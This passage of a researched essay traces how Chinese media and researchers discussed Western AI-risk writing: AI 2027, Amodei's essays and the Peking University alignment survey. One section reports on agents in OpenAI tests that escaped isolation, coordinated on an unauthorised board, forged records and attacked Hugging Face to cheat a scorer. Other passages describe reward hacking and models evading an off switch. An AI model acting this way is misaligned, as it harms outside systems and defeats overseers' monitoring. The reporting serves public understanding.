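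Outsiders have trouble checking Concordia's account because they often use its data. ChinaTalk used Concordia's database to estimate that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, accounts for about one in ten Chinese papers on frontier safety. The Cognitive Revolution used Concordia's monitoring platform to compare models, though it also cited similar results from FAR.AI, an American research organisation.

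Bias is most likely in the choice of what to cover, which readers can't check without following the Chinese sources themselves. The expert opinion section of issue 24 covers two essays, both calling for stronger governance of AI. Concordia reports Zhou's admission that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. But it doesn't summarise an essay by anyone on the other side, so English-language readers don't learn what the opponents argue.

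## 2025 and 2026: how Western essays on superintelligence were read in Chinese

WeChat accounts, bloggers and Zhihu users took up the most discussed Western essays of 2025 and 2026 within a day or so of publication, without waiting for Concordia or a translation grant. Like Bostrom's book, the essays were about superintelligence, but they also treated China as a rival or a threat, and Chinese writers had to decide how to handle those passages.

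### The first days of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up AI research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, has less computing power, and Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model, the numbers needed to run it. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

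A LessWrong post from that spring, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, analyses nine Chinese items about the scenario, nearly all from 4 to 7 April. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used the AI search tool Deep Research to look for more.

| Item | Where it appeared | Recorded engagement | US-China rivalry |
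|---|---|---|---|
| Article by AI Era (新智元) | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Missing from the timeline |
| Question and answers | Zhihu | 155,480 views, over 36 answers | Argued about at length |
| Video walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 views, 1 comment | Mostly kept |
| Excerpt from an interview with two of the co-authors | Bilibili | 844 views, no comments | Missing |
| Post by "AI Fish PhD" | Weibo | Not given | Mentioned briefly |
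| Long post by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Not given | Covered in detail |
| "A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Covered, including Taiwan |
| Post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | 1 like, 1 comment | A joke about China |
| Summary | Yumiok, a personal site | Not given | Missing |

The researchers concluded that engagement was low "across the board", but the Zhihu thread on their own list is a large exception, and AI Era's article may be another. They had no readership figure for that article, which was by far the most widely distributed. It appeared on WeChat less than a day after the scenario was published, then on Sina Finance, and finally on The Paper. Anything AI Era's editors leave out of a story can therefore be missing from several platforms.

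AI Era left China out of its summary of the timeline, but did not tone down the danger. It announced in its headline that the doomsday timeline had arrived and that humans would become NPCs, the scripted background characters in a video game. It quoted critics who thought the scenario unscientific, and reported that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 per cent. The summary goes from early 2026, when programming becomes automated, to late 2026, when AI takes over some jobs, and omits the entry between them, in which China wakes up to the importance of AGI. Liu Pangpang kept that entry in his own timeline two days later, and asked whether "we" hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule.

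This omission removes part of the argument as well as some politics. In *AI 2027*, the companies see signs that their AI is not doing what they intended, but they continue because each country is afraid of losing to the other. AI Era's timeline includes the warning that people have only months left to control their future, but leaves out the reason development continues.

Several of the Chinese items also described the scenario as 76 pages long, although it has 71. The researchers took the repeated mistake as a sign that writers were copying from one another. The Yumiok summary, for example, appeared two days after AI Era's article, gave the same wrong page count, and also left out China.

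Few people seem to have read the whole scenario in Chinese. The researchers found one complete translation, credited to Google's Gemini 2.5, with 105 views. They give the same number for the Bilibili walkthrough, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The Zhihu thread was much more popular than the translation, so they inferred that Zhihu users were reading the English original. Some users clearly knew the English debate, since they referred to Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Others could easily have read only AI Era's summary before going to the comments.

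### The Zhihu thread

A Zhihu user asked on 4 April what people thought of the former OpenAI researcher's predictions. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes the answers as more honest and less filtered than the other coverage.

A user called Hu Yiming linked the scenario to what they called the "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI, presumably a reference to the Manhattan Project. Hu accepted that AI might progress quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is. Zhang Shengwu doubted the timeline because, in Zhang's view, the scenario did not fully allow for how political instability and ordinary human behaviour could change the pace of AI and the prospects for alignment.

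Hu also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors. Secrecy matters to the plot, because stealing OpenBrain's weights is only useful if OpenBrain hasn't published them. If companies published their best models, no single company or government could keep such power to itself. But anyone could strip out the safeguards, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Users debated whether development should be open or closed, a current question in China, where leading companies release many of their models openly.

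Two users dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy. That purpose might explain why Chinese spies feature so heavily in it, but has no bearing on whether AI will soon speed up AI research. Another user, Arima Kana, was still critical but took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. His track record is a reasonable answer to the charge of science fiction, but it is weaker support for the later parts of the scenario, which depend on machines unlike any that existed when he made those predictions.

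The most common complaint was bias against China. Many users objected to their country being cast as the antagonist, and several attacked the American restrictions on selling chips to China. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by the user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28 per cent of OpenAI. Some went off topic and urged the government to "reunite with Taiwan".

A commenter under the LessWrong post blamed the scenario itself for this. Chinese readers had recently watched DeepSeek and China's electric car makers succeed, the commenter argued, so a story in which China catches up by theft sounded like more "China bad" talk and put them off before they reached the main point. The commenter thought a scenario in which Chinese laboratories competed with good models of their own would have worked better.

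It is less clear whether the Zhihu users replied to one another. Arima Kana's point about the track record contradicts the people who called the scenario science fiction, but the LessWrong post presents the answers side by side and does not mention any replies between users. They may have replied in the comments under individual answers. Zhihu had locked the question by 7 April, apparently because the site had accepted it as a trending post, so anyone who took a week to write a rebuttal probably could not have posted it there.

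The LessWrong post thanks Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, two of Kokotajlo's co-authors, for commenting on a draft, so at least some of the Zhihu users' criticism reached them in English. Nothing suggests that they replied on Zhihu.

### Four essays, 61 sources

A year later Calvin Duff collected a much larger sample for AI Frontiers. Duff is a British diplomat who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese, and he did the work on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He looked at how 61 mainland sources covered four works:

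- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which argues that the United States should protect its lead with an AI Manhattan Project;
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence;
- *AI 2027*;
- Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", from January 2026, on the main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them.

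"Superintelligence Strategy" got only six Chinese articles. "Situational Awareness" got 13, some of them a year after it was published, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making news with its returns. *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay got more than 20 each. Duff suggests that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 may have increased Chinese readers' interest in the subject. He estimates that total readership probably passed a million for *AI 2027* and for Amodei's essay, and was in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. Only six of the 61 sources had more than 100,000 views. On Zhihu, threads about *AI 2027* reached nearly 200,000 views.

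Duff rates AI Era and Synced (机器之心) as his best sources. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, comparing AI's power to a sword of Damocles. It called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of restricting chip exports to China. Duff thinks the writers for these accounts may influence policymakers and staff at Chinese AI companies. He cites Matt Sheehan's research on Chinese regulation, which describes how academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. That makes the influence plausible, but Duff does not trace any decision to a particular article.

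He found that about 52 of the sources, or 85 per cent, were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's claims. Only about nine took a side. He describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement".

Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, though Duff considers it a central theme of all four works. The figure was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for "The Adolescence of Technology". These percentages are based on small samples, and if Duff counted each source under only one work, the 18 per cent is about four articles.

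The gap between them does not necessarily mean that writers were more nervous about Amodei. China is one of the main characters in *AI 2027*, so the story is hard to retell without mentioning the rivalry. Amodei's essay covers several kinds of danger, so a writer can drop one and still have a coherent summary. He also wrote more harshly about China, describing the Chinese Communist Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

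A Chinese headhunting firm that translated Amodei's essay changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation but omitted the paragraph that singled out the CCP, his main example of authoritarian misuse. It kept the rest of his discussion of such misuse.

### Why one study found little interest and the other found a lot

The LessWrong researchers reported low engagement, which is compatible with Duff's report that every work he studied had at least hundreds of thousands of readers.

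The earlier study covered a few days and nine items, most of them by individual bloggers and video makers. Duff worked about a year later and could include articles from large financial and technology sites, and those articles had had months to collect readers. The two also used different measures. The LessWrong post covers likes and comments as well as views, for each item separately. Duff adds up estimated readership across all the coverage of a work, so twenty articles with 50,000 views each would add a million to his total even if none of them drew a comment.

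The single Zhihu thread in the LessWrong post had 155,480 views in spring 2025, and Duff gives a similar figure, nearly 200,000, for the Zhihu threads on *AI 2027*. If his count includes that thread, most of the thread's readers probably came in its first few weeks.

View counts don't measure how many people read a piece or how much of it they read. Someone who opens three articles about the same essay is counted three times, even if they read only the headlines. On Zhihu, a visitor may read one amusing answer and leave without seeing the careful one beneath it. A view may also be of a summary rather than the essay itself. Some of the million or more views for *AI 2027* were of versions that omitted the race between the two countries, so those readers could not have agreed or disagreed with that part of the argument.

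One commenter under the LessWrong post raised the separate problem that publicly available figures don't distinguish the general public from officials and leading researchers, who may discuss the same essays at length in private.

### Did writers censor themselves?

Both studies conclude that writers and editors probably made most of the cuts themselves. AI Frontiers cites the LessWrong post on this point, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

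The best evidence against a general order is that coverage varied so much. Five of the nine early items discussed the rivalry between the two countries, roughly the same share as Duff found for *AI 2027*. A ban on the subject would have produced more uniform results, at least on the larger platforms. The original works also stayed accessible in mainland China, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Commenters on LessWrong noted that the authorities block foreign sites from a list and can take months to add even a popular one. The authorities may not have noticed an English-language website.

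Some writers do seem to have been careful. Liu Wei's blog covers Chinese espionage and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers, but refers to China as "East Big" (东大). The programmer on Juejin describes everything, including Taiwan, under a title that calls it science fiction. The Bilibili walkthrough keeps most of the early material on China but skips protests against the Chinese government in one of the endings. Someone who only wanted to save time would have had little reason to cut that detail, although the video also leaves out the other ending and tells viewers to look it up.

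Other omissions have more ordinary explanations. The Yumiok summary may omit China because its author copied from AI Era, in which case only AI Era chose to leave it out. The Bilibili interview excerpt is also doubtful evidence of editing for content, though *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* treats it as such because it leaves out the section on the race with China. The uploader used only the first four sections of a three-hour conversation, so the excerpt also leaves out a section on whether superintelligence could transform science. Somebody who subtitled the first 46 minutes and then stopped would have produced the same video. Other editors may just have cut what they thought would bore their readers.

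A column from Taiwan, where mainland rules do not apply, is a useful comparison. A contributor to *Business Weekly* (商業周刊) summarised *AI 2027* on 24 April 2025 and posted an English version under the LessWrong post. The column introduces Kokotajlo through his past predictions, including American limits on chip exports to China, and says that AI could slip out of human control by 2030 if governments and companies race their competitors. It does not name those competitors, and it leaves out DeepCent, the stolen weights and the two endings.

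A writer with no mainland censor to fear also left out the Chinese side of the story, perhaps because the column was short and had a different purpose. It appeared just after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and the writer argues that governments rescuing companies from the tariffs might cut spending on AI safety, which they should protect. The writer also recommends small, reliable models built for particular tasks. Most of the mainland summaries offer no such advice. One column doesn't show what Taiwanese media did in general, but it suggests that not every missing reference to China is self-censorship.

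Some cases may still have involved official instructions. The Paper is state-owned, and an editor following an order would produce the same article as one being cautious. However, the researchers treat the copies on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper as one article, which suggests that AI Era had already removed China from the text before The Paper's editors saw it.

The LessWrong researchers proposed watching such omissions for signs of how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If AGI became a national security priority, they expected the authorities to block more foreign forecasts, control domestic discussion more tightly, and issue official messages about China's AI ambitions. One reader pointed out that a sophisticated censor might leave a forecast like *AI 2027* alone, because it predicts rather than advocates a catastrophe that China has an interest in avoiding. In May 2026 Duff still saw no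 coherent official line on these essays. By September, state media and the Foreign Ministry had responded to one of them within two days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The story did not portray China as a villain, so Chinese outlets could report it without deciding what to leave out.

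Lü Qian reported it the next morning in *AI智能体“组团作弊* (2026), for the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Lü wrote that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents couldn't solve some test problems by normal means, so they looked for a way to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, or details of how the test was scored. Lü also reported OpenAI's admission that a system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke in, had it been running.

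AI Era (新智元) published a longer account, *OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026), which Wall Street News also carried. It reads like a crime story in which the agents "pulled off a big one" as a gang. But AI Era had compared OpenAI's two documents with the independent report, and the article explains a detail that matters for alignment. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had ever solved. One agent found a way to calculate the answers directly, which would have earned full marks. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they had reached an answer, so they forged records and attacked other systems to get past the supposed check.

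This work is more careful than the 2025 timeline that left out China, and a reader with no English could learn a good deal from it about how an AI system goes wrong. But it still consists mainly of foreign findings retold in Chinese. Lü's article likewise quotes no Chinese researcher and does not address whether a Chinese developer would have caught its own agents any sooner.

### Amodei calls for a slowdown

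In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, companies in democracies to agree on common standards, and governments to coordinate worldwide. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him.

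He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed limits on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the output of another).

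The Chinese blogger Wali Cunfu (瓦砾村夫, 2026) covered the essay about an hour after it appeared, in *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同*. The article connected the essay with the resignation four days earlier of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused his employer and OpenAI in a post of gambling with everyone's lives. By the blogger's count, Coxon's post had more than 160 million views.

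Chinese writers translated the title differently. Wali Cunfu wrote that "we must slow the rhythm of the frontier", others wrote of "controlling" its pace, and Wall Street News used 踩刹车, "hit the brakes". Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing, and "hit the brakes" may suggest stopping. The site's report on his television interview the next day, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* by Long (龙), corrects that impression by putting Amodei's view that there is no need to "shut everything down" in the headline. It also covers Amodei's three steps and his doubts about an off switch, which a sufficiently capable model might evade.

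HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* gave Hong Kong readers a sympathetic and unusually full summary, including why Amodei wants a slowdown now but thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study, so working on them was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models visibly deceive and cheat, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. However, the summary refers to the countries he plans to hold back only as "rivals".

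The state-run *Global Times* was less discreet, calling the essay a Cold War script in a commentary of 13 September. The Beijing Daily's app carried the commentary the same day as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). According to HK01, in *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, the *Global Times* accepts that rapid progress has brought a real danger of losing control and that all of humanity shares the problem, but objects that Amodei wants to contain China while discussing global safety. It argues that a slowdown without China would be pointless and that cutting the country off would make accidents more likely, because China supplies so much of the world's AI, and so much of it openly.

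Supporters of Amodei's plan should answer that last argument. If Chinese companies keep advancing while American ones wait, the slowdown gains less time than he hopes. He wants to widen the American lead first and then use it to negotiate, but the restrictions that widen the lead also give China a reason to distrust the negotiation. The *Global Times* position also has a weakness, because countries can share the problem without sharing chips. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while each tried hard to keep its technology from the other.

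On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that "threat narratives" and hostile competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. That day the news site Guancha (观察者网), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), reported in detail what Amodei had written about China. He feared that China would break an agreement and gain a geopolitical advantage, so he wanted strict verification, and he insisted that a slowdown must protect the American lead. Many writers had left passages like these out of their articles on his January essay.

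Guancha was still careful with its wording, describing his last step as coordination among governments "with different political systems". A Taiwanese report on the same essay, United Daily News' (聯合新聞網) *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*, uses the blunter term "authoritarian states" (威權國家) when it explains whom the democracies are supposed to stay ahead of. The comparison suggests that repeating a foreigner's judgement of the Chinese political system was riskier for mainland writers than discussing rivalry with the United States, which they could do quite freely, particularly once official media had shown how to criticise it. This fits Wall Street News's translation of the January essay, where the missing paragraph was the one about the Party.

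### Motives, models and a martial arts manual

Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of the *Global Times*, treats the danger as real. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) writes that he believes Amodei does want to reduce the risks, and that nearly everyone he knows who uses the AI agent OpenClaw keeps it on a separate computer for fear of what it might do with their passwords and bank accounts. But he thinks Amodei also wants to hold back Chinese AI. In Hu's account, Chinese models are only three to six months behind and much cheaper, so American companies need China to slow down as well.

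Hu also calls it "pure nonsense" to say that China's open models are more likely to get out of control than America's closed ones, but he gives no reason. The subject had come up in the Zhihu thread on *AI 2027* seventeen months earlier, but his column doesn't mention that anyone had argued about it. He also doesn't discuss whether an extra year or two would help alignment researchers, although Amodei's proposal depends on that.

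On 17 September, the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reprinted a WeChat essay by Li Yuhua, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), which concentrates on what each American company stands to gain. Li argues that Anthropic hopes to turn its strength in safety into an industry standard, OpenAI needs relief from its enormous spending, and Musk wants time to catch up. The title compares the slowdown proposal to the Hongmen banquet (鸿门宴), a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. In Li's view, China must either accept tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside inspections, all built on American standards, or be blamed for rejecting global safety.

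The danger could be real even if Li's suspicions about the companies are correct, since a firm can profit from a true warning. The point about standards is stronger. Any agreement would need somebody to decide which tests count and who may inspect a data centre, and the country that writes those rules could favour its own companies. An American who favours a slowdown could accept all of this and propose drafting the tests jointly with Chinese researchers.

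She Zongming made a similar point more playfully in a DoNews column of 16 September, *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*. The column compares superintelligence to the Nine Yin Manual, a text in a Jin Yong novel that makes martial artists enormously powerful and can also drive them mad. In the novel, Wang Chongyang ends the fighting over the manual by winning a contest for it and locking it away, without studying it or letting his pupils do so. She Zongming thinks the fear of superintelligence is well founded. But Wang could act as referee because everyone respected him, he made no money from the manual and the rival schools accepted his judgement. She Zongming does not think any of this is true of Amodei.

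This comes much closer than most of the translations to what Benjamin Todd hoped for in 2018. A reader who has never heard of LessWrong can follow the problem through a story that Chinese people know well and see what a trustworthy referee would need.

Unlike Duff's sample, these articles are only a handful of examples, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the coverage had turned hostile by September. They do suggest that Chinese opinion was divided. Hu says he wrote his column because he had seen people in technology circles following Amodei's reasoning and treating the slowdown as a way to protect humanity. He says he respects them, but he doesn't name or quote them, or link to anything they wrote.

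## Where Chinese researchers argue about alignment, and how each space does on the five tests

Hu Xijin did not name the people in technology circles who had sided with Amodei, and a reader who wanted to hear from them would not have known where to look. Chinese researchers with views on alignment usually put them in a paper, most often in English. Objections tend to appear later in someone else's paper, at a talk, or in a private chat that outsiders can't read.

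### Papers in English and Chinese

Chinese researchers publish their English papers in the same places as everyone else. Wang, Duan and colleagues reviewed ways of aligning large models in *On the Essence and Prospect*, written for IJCAI, an international AI conference. They worked at Tongji, Fudan and Tsinghua universities, Microsoft Research Asia and an American university. Two of them, Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, also wrote an article about large models for a Chinese computing journal, so the same people can write for either audience. *Beyond Intentions*, a 2025 survey of misalignment by Qu, Huang and colleagues, also appeared in an English-language journal, though one of the institutions behind it is the Chinese army's engineering university.

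Some alignment papers are published in Chinese. China's national conference on computational linguistics published a survey of alignment by Xiong in August 2023 and another, from Peking University, by Ji and colleagues a year later. Both are free to read online. But surveys mostly organize other people's results, which leaves little room for new arguments.

Much of the original work is technical. Safe RLHF, for example, comes from Peking University and is a variant of a standard training method in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both helpful and harmful. Safe RLHF sets a limit on harmfulness and trains the model to be as helpful as possible within it. Other researchers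 can test a method like this and publish what they find, so they don't need a forum to argue about it. It is much harder to test whether a system far more capable than people would stay within such a limit.

### The Peking University survey

The 2024 survey in Chinese began as a much longer English preprint, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed the whole field for beginners in nearly 60 pages of text. By February 2024 the preprint had 24 authors, including Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 article on the risks of AGI, and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia.

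"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" sums up the aims of alignment as RICE, which stands for robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. People can understand the reasoning of an interpretable system, and can oversee and correct a controllable one. An ethical system respects human norms and values.

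The survey divides alignment work into two halves. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment means checking how well the trained system meets them, governing its use, and revising the requirements if necessary. Developers then use the revised requirements in the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle.

Ji and colleagues also describe two ways in which training goes wrong. In reward hacking, a system scores well on whatever its developers measure without doing what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a different goal that happened to match the intended one during training. In the video game CoinRun, an AI trained with the coin at the end of each level often ran to the end and ignored the coin after researchers moved it.

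It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned the wrong goal or is reward hacking. Suppose a language model trained to be helpful and harmless gives someone harmful details. If the people who rated its answers would have marked this one down, the model may have learned the wrong goal. If they had been giving high marks to anything that seemed helpful, the answer would be reward hacking. People on a forum would probably argue about such a case for a long time.

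Some of the arguments in the survey, one of the main Chinese surveys of the field, came from posts published a few years earlier on the English-language AI Alignment Forum. The survey says the danger is significant because there is a real chance of four things: people build superintelligent systems, the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals conflict with what people want, and people lose control of the future. It credits this argument to a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, which first appeared on the forum. It also cites a 2019 scenario by Paul Christiano from the same site.

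The authors announced the survey on LessWrong and invited readers to point out mistakes and missing references. One reader praised its explanation of how people might supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge themselves, and another linked to a more convenient copy, but neither disputed anything in it.

The team also opened a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* (2023), they said they meant it to be "an open platform for communication", where readers could raise questions publicly. A copy from May 2025 shows 133 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and no open questions. The team had not changed the page since the day after creating it. The count excludes closed questions, so they may have answered some and closed them. They also promised to reply to every email, which probably helped the people who wrote but could not help other readers.

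### What changed in Chinese, and who objected

Four of the authors wrote the Chinese version, which is 21 pages long in the conference proceedings, and they refer readers to the English text for fuller discussion. Their section on why alignment matters leaves out the four-part argument about losing control of the future, along with two surveys of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. They probably cut these for length, but people who read only Chinese see less of the reasoning behind the conclusion that the danger is serious.

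The Chinese version translates "existential risk" fairly literally as 存在性风险, but explains it as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The English text defines it more broadly, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. A few lines later, the Chinese version uses 生存风险, "survival risk", apparently for the same idea.

They do discuss some political questions. They warn that unrestrained competition and geopolitics could push advanced AI forward too fast, and suggest that agreement between countries could help prevent an arms race. They name no countries in that passage, so they do not have to consider whether any particular government would keep its word. They also give arguments for and against releasing models openly.

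A revised English version later came out in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, with "Contemporary" replacing "Comprehensive" in the title. Journal reviews are normally confidential, so readers can't tell what the authors changed in response to objections.

The public criticism is mild and comes from other papers. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) adopts the terms forward and backward alignment but says the distinction is often less strict than the survey makes it. It also distinguishes empirical alignment from prescriptive alignment, which includes giving a system explicit rules.

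Ji and colleagues had already accepted the point about strictness, writing in the Chinese version that the two halves are not separate and that backward alignment can take place during forward alignment. The papers differ more in what they mean by the terms. The 2025 paper defines backward alignment as changing the parameters of a trained model during or after deployment. In the survey, backward alignment is mainly about checking and governing a system, so retraining the system would start a new round of forward alignment.

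On LessWrong, someone who worked on the survey could have pointed this out in a comment the same day, but in papers both definitions can stay in use for years. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether different safety methods are likely to fail together, uses "backward alignment" in a sense close to the original. A student who reads all three papers could easily be confused.

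Tianyi Qiu, one of the survey's lead authors, describes it as "especially influential in China" in a funding appeal on Manifund, where he had reason to emphasize its influence. The two later papers are better evidence that researchers use the survey, though they don't show how influential it is in China in particular.

### Conferences, speeches and private groups

Senior Chinese scientists often discuss AI risk in speeches. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, including many talks to entirely Chinese audiences. This is good evidence that the scientists were not just trying to impress foreigners, but few people outside the room could have asked them questions.

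The big conferences bring Chinese and foreign researchers together. In July 2026, Concordia AI held a forum on the safety of advanced AI and AI agents at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which President Xi Jinping attended for the first time. The speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab. They discussed open models, AI that improves itself, and international governance. Concordia published the main points in English three weeks later. A summary like this is useful, but it can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and readers who disagree with Zhou can't reply to him there.

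Zhou's own work has received detailed criticism, though not at a conference. He proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a plot of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The accompanying paper sorts safety methods into three layers. The lowest makes a model roughly aligned, the second lets people intervene in it, and the third has the model reflect on its own behaviour and values.

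*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* questions where some methods belong. The paper puts training a model to forget dangerous knowledge in the lowest layer and training it on human feedback in the second, although both often work by adjusting the model in similar ways. Zhou could answer that he sorted methods by what they allow people to do, not by how they work. An objection that is harder to answer is that several entries, such as supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge, are still research goals, so listing them doesn't show how anyone would make an AGI safe.

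The essay compares this criticism to that of a 诤友, a friend who speaks frankly. But the essay is in English on Substack, and there is no sign that Zhou has replied.

Conferences and personal contacts do carry ideas to the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 to represent the country in international discussions of AI safety. The association's listed address is at Tsinghua University, and one of its leading members, Xue Lan, is an important outside adviser to China's cabinet. Singer and his co-authors trace the association back to a small group of scientists who began raising concerns in the late 2010s. They think a speech by Xi suggests that the group may be influencing China's leaders, but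 that the government supports it mainly because it wants a role in international discussions.

University reading groups are much harder to follow. Public accounts of the fellowship at NYU Shanghai give attendance figures and participants' opinions of the course, but not what they said about the readings. Other groups may never have published anything.

The liveliest arguments might happen in private WeChat groups. Researchers everywhere try out half-formed ideas on people they know, and in China they would most likely do so on WeChat. Outsiders can't search or count these groups, and new members normally don't see earlier messages, so a group could hold excellent debates for years and leave nothing for later students to read.

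### "An Alignment Forum But WeChat"

A commenter on *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found the scientists' thinking "narrow and shallow" given their seniority, and wondered how healthy the wider field was. The commenter added in brackets, "Should someone make an Alignment Forum But WeChat?"

Nobody seems to have taken up the suggestion, but the reader then looked at a map of scientific papers from CSET, a Georgetown research centre. It showed eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than a tenth of the papers were Chinese. These clusters were mostly about resisting attacks, explaining AI decisions and training systems to act safely. The Chinese share was lower in another 11 clusters, including one on the internal workings of models.

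This rough check counts only papers, so it would miss the kind of conceptual writing that appears on the Alignment Forum. The result is also hard to interpret. Chinese researchers may have little use for a forum because they work on problems that suit papers, or they may choose those problems because papers are the only thing they can publish.

They have good reason to write papers. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* says one of its chief scientists is the lead author of about 60 papers in the top class of the China Computer Federation's ranking. The three conferences it names cover computer networks, databases and data mining, which suggests that the ranking matters more here than the subject. It also lists RICE among the achievements of the team behind the survey. A researcher with a new idea and a free month will probably try to write a paper, even if a forum post would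 explain the idea better.

Most of these researchers can read English, and so can the people they most want to reach. Many younger researchers already follow the debate on X. In 2024 two people at Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua about AI risk and published the results in English on the Alignment Forum. A reader asked whether their questions were similar enough to those in other surveys for a fair comparison, which a journal reviewer might have taken months to ask.

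More discussion may not be the most useful thing. A commenter on the EA Forum argued that clear demonstrations of misaligned AI would do more to persuade people in China than translating LessWrong articles. That seems right for engineers who doubt the problem exists. The argument is less convincing for people who already accept the problem and disagree about what to do, because an experiment on today's models can't settle every question about more capable ones.

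The most obvious loss is that arguments go unfinished. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 he credited that letter with delaying GPT-5, and in the same interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. He may have a way to reconcile these positions, perhaps that a short pause gives people time to build the shields. On a forum, someone would have asked him, and others could have used his answer.

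Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has a more interesting unfinished argument. He says the next generation of AI must be more controllable, but also that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot obey people completely. How much freedom it needs, and over which decisions, matters a great deal. LessWrong users have argued about this kind of conceptual question for years, and a speech is a poor place to work through it.

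Researchers can sometimes publish a conceptual idea by making it technical. The Chinese version of the Peking University survey has one sentence on the view that an AI's values should keep improving over time, not stay fixed. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a similar concern that language models would reinforce the beliefs of their own time, including moral mistakes. To publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they presented this as a technical problem and built a benchmark for it. That made the idea easier to test, but a good philosophical objection without a benchmark would have been much harder to publish there.

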